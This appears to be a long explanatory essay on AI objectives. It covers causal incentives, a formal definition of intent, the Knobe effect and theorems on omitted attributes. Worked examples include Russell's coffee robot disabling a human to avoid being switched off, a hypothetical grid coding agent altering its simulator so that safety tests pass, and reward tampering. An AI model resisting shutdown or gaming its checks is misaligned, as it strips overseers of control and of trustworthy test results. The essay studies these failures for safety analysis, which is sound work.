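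Everitt and colleagues prove that one can often reach the same answer without numbers. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if some path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. Emissions fail this condition because no arrows lead out of them. Fuel prices fail it because the dispatcher's plan doesn't affect them, even though the dispatcher would benefit from lower prices. A path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee it. If coal and gas both cost $30 per MWh, the path from plan to fuel to cost would still exist, but every plan would cost $3,000 whichever fuel it used.

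The main example from Everitt and colleagues is a program that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so the opinions lie on a causal path from the posts to the score. The program may score higher by making the user more emotional if emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring it on predicted clicks instead, using a separate model of what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. This removes the path through the user's opinions. The posts would still change those opinions, perhaps for the worse, but the changes would be a side effect. The incentive can return if the separate model learns from users whose opinions the posts have already changed.

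### Making the outcome certain

An incentive concerns what a system could gain by controlling something, which is not quite the same as why it acted. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) try to define the reason itself, meaning the intention *with which* an agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes this from an intention for the future and from intentional action. Their basic definition compares the action the agent took with an alternative. The agent intended to cause an outcome if the alternative would have been just as good for the agent had it been certain to cause that outcome.

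The first example is Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurance company were certain to pay him anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The same test gives the expected results for Bratman's two pilots. Terror Bomber intends to kill the children, because he would have no reason to bomb if the children were certain to die anyway. Strategic Bomber does not intend to kill them, because he would still have a factory to destroy.

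Ward and colleagues refine the definition in two ways. The first covers actions taken for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice, for example, gives to charity to help others, to look good and to reduce her tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The definition therefore lets an investigator fix a group of outcomes together, but it must be the smallest group that makes the alternative just as good. Otherwise they could add the charity's newsletter to the group and conclude that Alice donated to receive it. The second refinement excludes outcomes that happen by luck. If a user falls asleep with a video app running, the recommendation program gets its watch time without having caused it, so it did not intend that outcome on that occasion.

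The main condition in the formal definition is:

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with the outcomes *Y* fixed as they would be under π]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative, and *Y* is the smallest suitable group of outcomes. For the dispatcher, π is coal-first and π′ is gas-first. A gas-first plan that was certain to emit 80 tonnes would still cost $4,200, so it would be no more attractive. A gas-first plan that was certain to cost $3,300 would be just as good as coal-first. The dispatcher therefore intends the low cost but not the emissions.

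The fuel also passes the test, because the gas-first plan would cost $3,300 if it burned the same amounts of each fuel as the coal-first plan. The dispatcher therefore intends to burn 80 MWh of coal, even though nobody would call that the program's purpose. Ward and colleagues want this result, since they hold that someone who intends an end also intends the necessary steps towards it. But their test then separates side effects from ends and means without separating ends from means. The diagram shows that second difference, because cost is the utility node and the fuel matters only through its effect on cost.

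They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if that outcome lies on a path from decision to utility, the same condition Everitt and colleagues found for incentives. The two concepts can still give different answers about a particular outcome, as in the case of a carbon price.

### Changing the prices

All these calculations used the dispatcher's objective, which an investigator may not have. A program that maximised emissions would also choose coal-first at the original prices. The definition gives the opposite results for that program. A gas-first plan that was certain to emit 80 tonnes would be just as good as coal-first, and one that was certain to cost $3,300 would not.

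Lowering the price of gas from $45 to $25 makes the two programs choose different plans. The coal-first plan now costs $2,900 and the gas-first plan $2,600, so the cost minimiser switches to gas-first. The emissions maximiser stays with coal-first because the emission rates haven't changed.

Suppose next that the government charges the grid company for each tonne of carbon dioxide, and the company adds the charge to the dispatcher's objective. Gas costs $45 again. An arrow now runs from emissions to cost, and the totals are as follows.

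| Carbon price per tonne | Coal-first total | Gas-first total | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3,300 | $4,200 | Coal-first |
| $20 | $4,900 | $5,200 | Coal-first |
| $30 | $5,700 | $5,700 | Either |
| $40 | $6,500 | $6,200 | Gas-first |

The gas-first plan costs $900 more in fuel and emits 30 tonnes less, so it becomes the cheaper plan only when the carbon charge exceeds $30 per tonne. At $20 per tonne, the dispatcher has an incentive to control emissions, because it would save $600 if the same fuel emitted 50 tonnes rather than 80. Yet it returns the same plan as it did with no charge. Someone who saw only the schedule would conclude that the charge had not changed the program's objective.

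Changing the gas price would correct that mistake. With gas at $35, coal-first is still $300 cheaper if there is no carbon price, but gas-first is $300 cheaper if the carbon price is $20. Unchanged behaviour in one situation therefore doesn't prove indifference, because the incentive may be too weak to change the decision there.

At a carbon price of $20, the dispatcher does not intend the 80 tonnes, despite its incentive. A gas-first plan that was certain to emit 80 tonnes would cost $5,800, more than either real option. Ward and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robotic surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die even with it. The robot is trying to influence whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies in surgery, the robot did not intend the death. At $40, the dispatcher does intend its low emissions, as a means to a lower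 bill, because it would go back to coal-first if that plan were certain to emit only 50 tonnes and so cost $5,300.

### Tests on trained systems

Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition for systems whose objective nobody can read. An investigator fixes an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. If it does, the outcome was probably part of its reason for acting. They prove that the two definitions agree when the system responds optimally to every change in its surroundings and chooses its actual policy over the alternative only if that policy is strictly better for it. The second condition rules out ties, which the dispatcher might settle by the order of its list.

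Ward and colleagues first applied the method to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the far right of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on such levels by reinforcement learning. When they then put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent still headed for the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had never intended to get the coin, although its training had rewarded it for doing so. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went to the coin wherever it was, and they conclude that this agent did intend to get it.

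The comparison is good evidence that the two agents had learned different goals, because they behaved differently after the same change. It fits the formal definition less closely, because an agent still has to get a coin placed directly in front of it, however easy that is. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody could check every combination of outcomes, so they can show only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour.

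Their other tests used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended chewing the aspirin unless the user was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

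In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When asked for a breakfast idea, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and once the user had, it moved on to "banana". Getting the user to say "monkey" was therefore a means, much as coal is for the dispatcher.

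In one test by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user how to make the explosive. The researchers offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful.

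The added sentence both fixed an outcome and gave GPT-4 a warning, and either could explain the refusal. A control prompt that named C-4 without claiming any knowledge of it would help to separate the two. If GPT-4 refused that prompt too, the user's knowledge probably played no part in the original refusal. Ward and colleagues report single exchanges with no counts, and they note that a model's responses can depend on subtle details of a prompt. Their examples show how one might run such a test but are weak evidence about what GPT-4 generally intends.

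### The choice of diagram

These results all depend on the diagram being right, and more than one diagram can be right. In the scheme from the previous section, a regulator hands out next year's free pollution permits in proportion to this year's emissions. For a dispatch program that minimises today's bill, there is still no arrow from emissions to the bill. For the company, which cares about profits over several years, arrows run from emissions to permits and from permits to profit. The same emissions can therefore be a side effect of the program's decision and a means to profit for the company that installed it.

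A diagram can also represent the world as it is or as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues borrow a well-known philosophical example to show why this matters. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over. An investigator who drew the true situation, with a single node for the uncle and the pedestrian, might wrongly conclude that he did. Investigators may not know what a trained network's own diagram looks like, or whether it has anything like one.

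Closely linked effects cause a further problem. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that Terror Bomber doesn't strictly need the children to die, only to seem dead until the war is over. The causal diagram can then be drawn in two ways, neither obviously false. If an arrow runs from the children's deaths to their seeming dead, the deaths are a means. If separate arrows run from the bombing to each of these effects, the deaths are a side effect, which is very hard to believe.

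Burning coal and producing carbon dioxide are at least as closely linked, because they are parts of one chemical reaction. There is still good reason to draw them as separate nodes, because the gas can be captured at the chimney while the plant produces the same power, and free equipment that did this would not change the dispatcher's choice. Someone who drew them as a single node on the path to low cost could conclude that the dispatcher intends the emissions. The case for separate nodes is weaker where nobody can change one effect without changing the other.

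Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that diagrams also do not show how strong an incentive is. A carbon price of one cent adds the same arrow as a price of $1,000. They add that the causal relationships have to be known in advance, and that relationships that change over time are hard to express in a diagram. Knowing the relationships in advance is less of a problem when the arrows follow from how someone designed the system, as they do for the dispatcher.

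### Direct and oblique intent

The law does not always excuse people for harms that were only side effects. It distinguishes *direct* intent, which is aiming at a result, from *oblique* or indirect intent, which is acting while virtually certain that a result will follow, without aiming at it. Hal Ashton, who has studied how the law might define intent for algorithms, gives the example of someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on the aircraft. The bomber does not need the passengers to die and might prefer them to survive, but still counts as having indirectly intended murder.

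In most other respects, Ward and colleagues' definition meets Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of intent, which they summarise. The agent has to foresee that its action could cause the result, but the result needn't be likely, and the attempt needn't succeed. The necessary steps towards an intended result are also intended. But Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent, so it doesn't count Bob as intending to destroy Alice's car, even if he was certain the fire would destroy it.

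Oblique intent depends on foresight as well as incentives, so the information a program has now matters. The original dispatcher has no emission rates, so it cannot foresee any emissions and has neither kind of intent. With a carbon price of $20 per tonne in its objective, it calculates each plan's emissions and still chooses coal-first. If a program can foresee anything, that is close to oblique intent. The company's engineers may have the required foresight in both cases, since they probably know that burning coal produces emissions.

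*Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (2022) argues that calling something a side effect of an algorithm requires knowing what the algorithm is for. It draws on medicine, where the same idea is familiar. Sildenafil, now sold as Viagra, began as a treatment for heart disease. Its effect on erections was a side effect until the manufacturer decided to sell the drug for that purpose, although the drug acted on the body in the same way before and after the decision.

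### Knobe's chairman

Ordinary speakers distinguish intended outcomes from side effects differently from both the causal definitions and the law. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories, chosen at random. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other story was identical except that the programme helped the environment, and the chairman didn't care about that either.

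The chairman's reasons are the same in both stories, but 82% of those who read about the harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe then repeated the experiment on 42 people with a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally, compared with 30% who said he had intentionally taken them out of danger when the order did that. Across both experiments, the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 were 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

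If the harm to the environment were certain in advance, whatever the chairman decided, he would still want the programme for its profits. By this test he did not intend the harm, though most people called it intentional. Oblique intent fits their answer, because he knew the harm would follow. But he knew just as well that the other programme would help, and most people did not call that help intentional, so foresight alone can't explain the difference.

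Many researchers have since found the same pattern in other countries and with other stories, though usually in small or unrepresentative groups. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, tested the chairman story on a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harm story 90.5% said the chairman acted intentionally, against 7.5% in the help story, a wider gap than almost any earlier study had found. The gap was larger among managers and smaller among first-generation immigrants, but it did not vary with personality. Those comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The main result is about as secure as any in this area, at least for Germany.

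Researchers agree much less about the cause. *The Knobe Effect*, a review, divides the explanations into those that refer to people's concept of intentional action and those that do not. Knobe's explanation belongs in the first group, since he thinks moral judgement helps determine when people apply the concept. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested instead that people say "intentionally" to blame the chairman, without meaning that he really acted with that intention. Knobe noted in his reply that they did not dispute his findings about how people use the word, so the disagreement was about what those findings show.

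Other researchers think that morality matters less than it seems to. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews work by Uttich and Lombrozo, who propose that people are responding to the breaking of a norm, moral or not. *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008) argues that people see the harm as a cost that the chairman knowingly accepts in return for profit. In one of Machery's examples, a man who wants a large smoothie is told that it now costs an extra dollar and says he doesn't care. Most people say he paid the extra dollar intentionally, although there is nothing wrong with paying it. If Machery is right, the carbon price would affect how people judge the dispatcher, because without it the emissions cost the program nothing.

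Schmidt-Petri and colleagues infer from the differences between groups that there is almost certainly no single explanation. That seems too strong, because one process could produce different answers in people who disagree about how bad the harm is or how much a chairman ought to care.

*The Group Knobe Effect* reports that people are also more likely to attribute intentions to a group when the side effects of its actions are bad. People who say an oil company damages the climate on purpose may therefore say so mainly because they think the damage is bad and that the company knew about it. Their claim is poor evidence that the company had any use for the damage.

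Results for machines are more mixed. *You Did That on Purpose!* compared judgements of a human, a humanoid robot and an android, a robot built to look much more like a person. The effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot. People may apply the pattern to whatever looks enough like a person, but with only two robots it is hard to know which features mattered. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI system when both had made the same decision. They also gave the developer a strong causal role, which reduced what they attributed to the human user.

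Language models can also show the bias when they judge whether an action was intentional. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared several models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. Before fine-tuning, the models rated good and bad side effects as similarly intentional. Afterwards, every model rated the bad ones as more intentional, as people do. If an investigator asks a fine-tuned model whether a system caused some harm on purpose, the answer could therefore depend on how bad the harm was, even if the system's reasons were the same.

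## What mathematics says about quantities an objective leaves out

At its original prices, the dispatcher emits 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the most that any plan meeting the demand could emit, although its objective does not include emissions. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) describes the general pattern, in which a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can change "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". People may care a great deal about one of those variables even though it does not affect the objective.

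An omitted quantity is reliably at risk only when it competes with the objective for something, such as money, land or time. For example, the dispatcher's emissions are as high as possible when coal is the cheaper fuel and as low as possible when gas is, although its objective omits emissions in both cases.

### Ten units of a shared resource

A smaller example shows how such indifference can hurt people who value what the objective omits. Suppose ten units of a resource are split between output, *s*, and keeping the air clean, *a*, so that *s* + *a* = 10. A split is worth √*s* + √*a* to the people affected, so each extra unit of either good is worth less to them than the one before. The system's objective is *s* alone, and the system starts at *s* = 2.

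| Output *s* | Clean air *a* | True value √*s* + √*a* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Raising output helps at first, because people have plenty of clean air and little output. The benefit peaks at *s* = 5. By *s* = 8 people are only as well off as they were at the start, and beyond that they are worse off than they would have been without the system. The system's own score keeps rising, so it continues to 10. Anyone who checked only the first three units would have concluded that the objective was good.

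The loss of clean air is still a side effect, however extreme it becomes, because the system would have no reason to remove a filter that cleaned the air without using any of the ten units.

The damage also depends on how the true value combines *s* and *a*. If people valued a split at *s* + *a*, every split would be worth 10, and leaving the air out of the objective would do them no harm.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

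Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this kind of loss is certain. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility rises with each of them. A robot's objective includes only *J* of these attributes (*J* < *L*) and rises with each one it includes. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and at that limit, raising any attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until its score is as close as possible to the highest attainable.

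The first result is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute left out of its objective ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed room to raise one that the objective includes, and score better, so the state would not be final.

A floor may be tolerable, so this result alone doesn't establish a disaster. Their second result concerns when the person's utility must eventually fall below any given level, whichever attributes the designers mention and however the robot optimises. It has two conditions:

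- For every utility level *u*, the set of states that are possible and worth at least *u* is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

The first condition is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete objective that the robot pursues without limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. This condition fails for the value *s* + *a* if air can fall below zero, because extra output would always make up for the loss. The ten-unit example does not meet the second condition, because air stops at zero and the true value can never drop below 3.16. The theorem therefore guarantees unlimited harm only where the omitted quantity can get worse without limit, and an investigator would have to find out whether it can.

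"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a program that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective. The true value is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The true value is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If none can go below zero, a program that maximises the sum of the first two ends with about 7.1 for each of them and zero for the others, a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, true value eventually fell below its starting level for every pair of attributes tested as the objective.

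An objective can include everything people care about and still lead to low true value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report that Neth, reviewing the theorem earlier that year, found it insightful but thought it covered too few kinds of imperfect objective. They therefore studied objectives that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. Call a state efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. If the range of possible states is bounded, an objective of this kind can drive true value down to a level η or below exactly when some efficient state is worth η or less.

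In the ten-unit example, every split that uses all ten units is efficient, including the one that leaves no clean air. An objective of 3√*s* + √*a* includes the air but gives output three times the weight. The system then chooses *s* = 9 and *a* = 1, for a true value of 4.00, which is lower than at the start. With an objective of 2*s* + *a*, which also includes the air, the system leaves no clean air.

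Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but acknowledge that they don't show anyone is likely to write one. That likelihood depends partly on how the errors in an objective are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a result about choosing options with ever higher scores on an imperfect measure. As very large errors become more common relative to very large true values, extra optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. Someone who knew only that an objective was imperfect could not tell whether extra optimisation would be useful, useless or harmful.

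### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the arrangement prevent the loss. Both proofs keep the compactness condition and add assumptions of smoothness and diminishing returns.

One remedy is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute at its current level, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. In the 2019 thread reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell similarly suggested designing systems to be "minimally invasive" towards parts of the world whose value is unclear. In the ten-unit example, though, keeping *a* at 8 leaves *s* at 2, so the system protects the air but achieves nothing useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

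The other remedy is regular updating. At each check, the person writes a new objective that rewards the attributes that would currently add the most utility for the room they take up. In the ten-unit example, that means rewarding output until *s* reaches 5 and then stopping. Checks have to be frequent relative to the robot's speed. If the person first checked after output had risen by seven units, *s* would be 9 and the true value would be 4.00, already below the starting point.

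The guarantee also requires an *efficient* robot, which lowers unmentioned attributes only when this frees resources for the mentioned ones. A robot without that restriction might destroy a lot of clean air for a tiny gain in output. With the worst such robot, the most the person can guarantee is that nothing changes, by switching it off immediately. Combining frequent updates with a robot that preserves unmentioned attributes works better than either remedy alone, because utility then converges to the best attainable level.

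Under the stated conditions, these proofs support LeCun's case for updating objectives quickly. In response to LeCun's Facebook example, Russell said that the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system in the first place. Both points fit the model, in which updating works but damage can build up between updates. The proofs also assume that the robot does not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective.

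### The coffee robot

Russell's coffee-fetching robot is more likely to earn its reward if it interferes with a human. Russell described the example as a toy Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions, chance helps determine what happens next, and the agent collects rewards. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it does so, but it can prevent this by pressing a button that disables the human.

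Suppose that success is worth 1, that the human has a 0.1 chance of switching the robot off, and that disabling the human costs 0.01 in effort and always works. The expected scores are then:

- leave the human alone: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90
- disable the human: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The robot disables the human, as it does whenever the chance of a shutdown is greater than the loss from preventing one. In Russell's version, preventing a shutdown involves no loss, so he could say that any chance of one, however small, was enough.

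Unlike the lost air, which was a side effect, disabling the human is a means of getting the coffee. If the human were certain never to touch the switch, disabling them would lower the score from 1 to 0.99, and the robot would leave them alone. If someone revived the human while the robot was still on its way, the robot would have a reason to disable them again. The objective doesn't mention the human, the switch or the robot's survival. The robot acts as if it wanted to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off.

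Tony Zador objected in the thread that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. The model can include this risk. If disabling the human leads other people to stop the robot with probability *r*, the expected score is 0.99 − *r*, so the attack is a bad idea when *r* is above 0.09. He is right that the result depends on the figures. But he also suggested that an all-powerful robot could just as well protect itself by putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch, and Russell replied that preventing anyone from switching it off was one of the things researchers wanted to avoid.

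### The safeguard reply

LeCun's main reply was that designers would add a safeguard term to the objective. He compared leaving one out to building a car without brakes. In the example, a penalty *p* lowers the score for disabling the human to 0.99 − *p*, so any penalty above 0.09 is enough to make doing so the worse choice. LeCun also said that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. That is true in this example, where staying on is worth at most a tenth of a cup of coffee.

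The penalty has to grow with the value of success, however. If success were worth 100 instead of 1, disabling the human would score 99.99 and leaving them alone would score 90, so the penalty would have to exceed 9.99. This is the problem of wrong trade-off rates again, since an objective can include a harm and still give it too little weight.

A safeguard term also covers only the harms it describes. Suppose the designers set the penalty for disabling the human at 1, which is enough to deter the robot from doing so. If the robot could instead lock the human out of the room for 0.02 in effort, it would do so and score 0.98. The designers could then add a penalty for locking doors, but Richard Mallah, another participant in the thread, argued that there are too many such caveats to add each one to an objective. Russell likewise saw "no hope" of working out the right value function in advance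 and putting it into the machine.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give this answer a mathematical form. They imagine a highly capable coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both steps are means to a better score, and they create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues grant that designers can usually patch any one failure after identifying it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

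They measure how much information about people's true preferences an objective must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely. Their lower bound is

information needed ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*.

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could achieve for any one exact outcome. *D* compares the required value with the value an agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become harder to pick out. If an arbitrary objective yields a value of about 0.01, safety requires 0.5, and *p* is one in a thousand, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2,300 bits, or less than 300 characters of text. If *p* is one in a billion, the bound is about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues think real cases are far worse, with perhaps terabytes needed to specify one outcome and millions or billions of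 outcomes to cover.

These estimates depend heavily on assuming that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that knowing how bad one blackout is would not help predict how bad another is. A second version of the theorem lets groups of similar outcomes share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much, but their argument assumes that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. That is doubtful for a power grid, where keeping the lights on in some way is much easier than producing one exact sequence of events. The theorem makes Russell's answer precise, but it does not show how many harms a careful designer would miss.

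They also prove that a poor objective can still be useful to a limited agent. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, some objective improves on the starting point when optimised to some level. In the ten-unit example, moving three units into output helped, but moving all eight did not.

### Does a lower bound on cost help?

LeCun later claimed that cost minimisation is safe when the cost has a lower bound of zero. Rewriting the earlier examples as costs tests this claim. If failing to fetch coffee has a cost of 1 and effort has the same cost as before, leaving the human alone has an expected cost of 0.10 and disabling them has a cost of 0.01. The robot therefore still disables the human, even though neither cost is below zero. In the ten-unit example, the cost 10 − *s* reaches its lower bound exactly when no clean air is left.

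The bound does limit what a system can gain. The coffee robot can never gain more than 0.10 on its objective, so any larger penalty will deter it from a harm that the penalty covers. This helps a designer choose the size of a penalty, but it doesn't deter harms that nobody has listed. All the results from Cross and colleagues concern bounded objectives, so a bound does not rule out catastrophe.

The commentary in *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs* suggests that the important distinction is instead between convex problems, where any locally best solution is the best overall, and non-convex ones. But optimising can push an omitted quantity to an extreme even in a convex problem. The dispatcher's problem is convex, and at the original prices its solution still has the highest possible emissions.

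A target might seem safer than a cost that always rewards having less of something. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a system that should produce 15 widgets, with a cost of (*v* − 15)² for producing *v*. It could apparently do its job in the ordinary way and stop. But if production varies at random, the expected cost is

E[(*v* − 15)²] = Var(*v*) + (E[*v*] − 15)².

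Hitting 15 on average removes only the second term. If production has a standard deviation of 2, the expected penalty is 4, and cutting the standard deviation to 1 lowers the penalty to 1. The system therefore gains from controlling whatever makes production vary. In the post, the system builds spare capacity, takes over its suppliers and eventually removes people who get in the way. The first two steps are plausible ways to steady production. The last is less plausible, because reducing the standard deviation from 0.1 to zero lowers the penalty by only 0.01, and even a small penalty for effort would outweigh that.

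### Ideal optimisers

These results describe systems that fully optimise a fixed objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot approaches the best possible score, Cross and colleagues take optimising power to infinity, and the agent in the main theorem from Marklund and colleagues knows its environment and picks the best policy for it. The dispatcher fits this description because the cheapest plan is easy to calculate. Training a neural network does not guarantee full optimisation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which adjust a system step by step towards outputs that earn more reward, and proves that they can stall at mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. So a proof about the best way to score well does not show that a trained system will find that way, or that it pursues the score at all.

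## Whether training on a loss gives a system a stake in outcomes

The grid company might also train a neural network to forecast, each morning, the probability of a power shortage that evening. The forecasts depend on many adjustable parameters, which start out random. A training program gives the network the conditions on some past morning, compares its forecast with what happened that evening, and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have improved the forecast. It repeats this many thousands of times.

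"Better" here means a lower loss. A common choice is the log loss. If the network gives a shortage the probability *q*, its loss is −ln *q* when a shortage follows and −ln(1 − *q*) when none does. If the forecast is 60% and there is a shortage, the loss is 0.51. One update might raise the forecast for similar mornings to 65%, which would have had a loss of 0.43. The push on the forecast is proportional to *y* − *q*, where *y* is 1 after a shortage and 0 otherwise.

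The training program calculates the loss after each forecast and uses it only to change the network's parameters, so the network never receives it. After training, the company could delete the loss formula without changing the forecasts, whereas the dispatcher could not choose a plan without its cost formula. Saying that someone trained a network to minimise a loss therefore describes the network's history and leaves open whether it pursues anything when it runs.

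### Being selected for something and pursuing it

Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and it gave people many traits that help them do so. But few people want descendants as such. If they did, far more would donate eggs and sperm. A cactus is also a product of selection, and it keeps growing spines in a greenhouse without pursuing anything. Training on a loss could likewise produce a network that wants something other than low loss, or one that wants nothing.

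Suppose an agent learns by reinforcement to find the exit in a series of mazes where the exit door is always red. In a new maze with a blue door and some red objects, it might go to the door or to the objects, and either choice would fit everything its training rewarded. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin shows that this can happen.

A network that knew enough about its own training could have a goal that concerned its reward, even if it never observed that reward. One argument that reward can't be an agent's goal starts from the fact that in standard reinforcement learning the agent chooses each action without seeing the reward, which only the training program uses. The argument also relies on the premise that nothing can pursue what it has no access to. That premise is too strong, because people pursue things they will never observe, such as being remembered after they die.

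An agent is more likely to adopt reward as its goal if its designers show it a running score while it acts, because "raise that number" is a simple rule that works in every training maze. An agent that learned this rule would gain from tampering with the scoring program, while one that learned to reach doors would not, even though the two might behave identically in training.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* names the general mistake the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, which is the belief that training produces a model that actually achieves the lowest possible loss. The gap between the trained model's loss and the lowest possible one has three parts:

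gap = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best rule. Estimation error arises because the network learns from only a sample of the situations it will meet. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best parameters. None of the three can be negative, and in practice none is zero, so the assumption is almost certainly false for any real system.

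That doesn't yet show that trained systems have goals of their own. A forecaster that says 31% when it should say 30% has made an error, but the error doesn't suggest that it has a different aim. The estimation error matters most for goals, because many different rules fit a finite set of examples. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a vision model that had learned to associate foliage with insects and could fail on an insect photographed somewhere else. A wrong rule of this kind produces wrong labels in a classifier, but it can lead an agent that plans to pursue the wrong thing competently, as with the red objects.

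### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

Even a system trained only to forecast accurately, which seems the least likely kind to have a stake in what happens, might have one, because it can make a forecast accurate by influencing the outcome. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who is playing for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game.

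Suppose that the grid company publishes its forecasts, and that customers respond to a warning by charging their cars and batteries early, which makes a shortage more likely. With invented figures:

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a shortage | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 |

The company published the correct chance of a shortage in both the first and last forecasts. The last forecast has a much lower loss because publishing it made the evening easy to predict, but it also nearly doubled the number of shortages.

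Whether training favours the last forecast depends on how the company trains the network. If it uses records from years when it kept its forecasts private, no forecast can affect the outcomes in the data, so training does not reward influencing customers.

The company might instead keep training the network on each evening's result after publishing. Each update treats that result as given and moves the forecast towards it. At a forecast of 50%, the average update is zero, because shortages follow half the time. At 70%, the updates push the forecast up, because shortages follow 80% of the time, and it will probably end near 95%. The forecasts have then made shortages more predictable, but this is a side effect, because no update favoured the forecasts for doing so.

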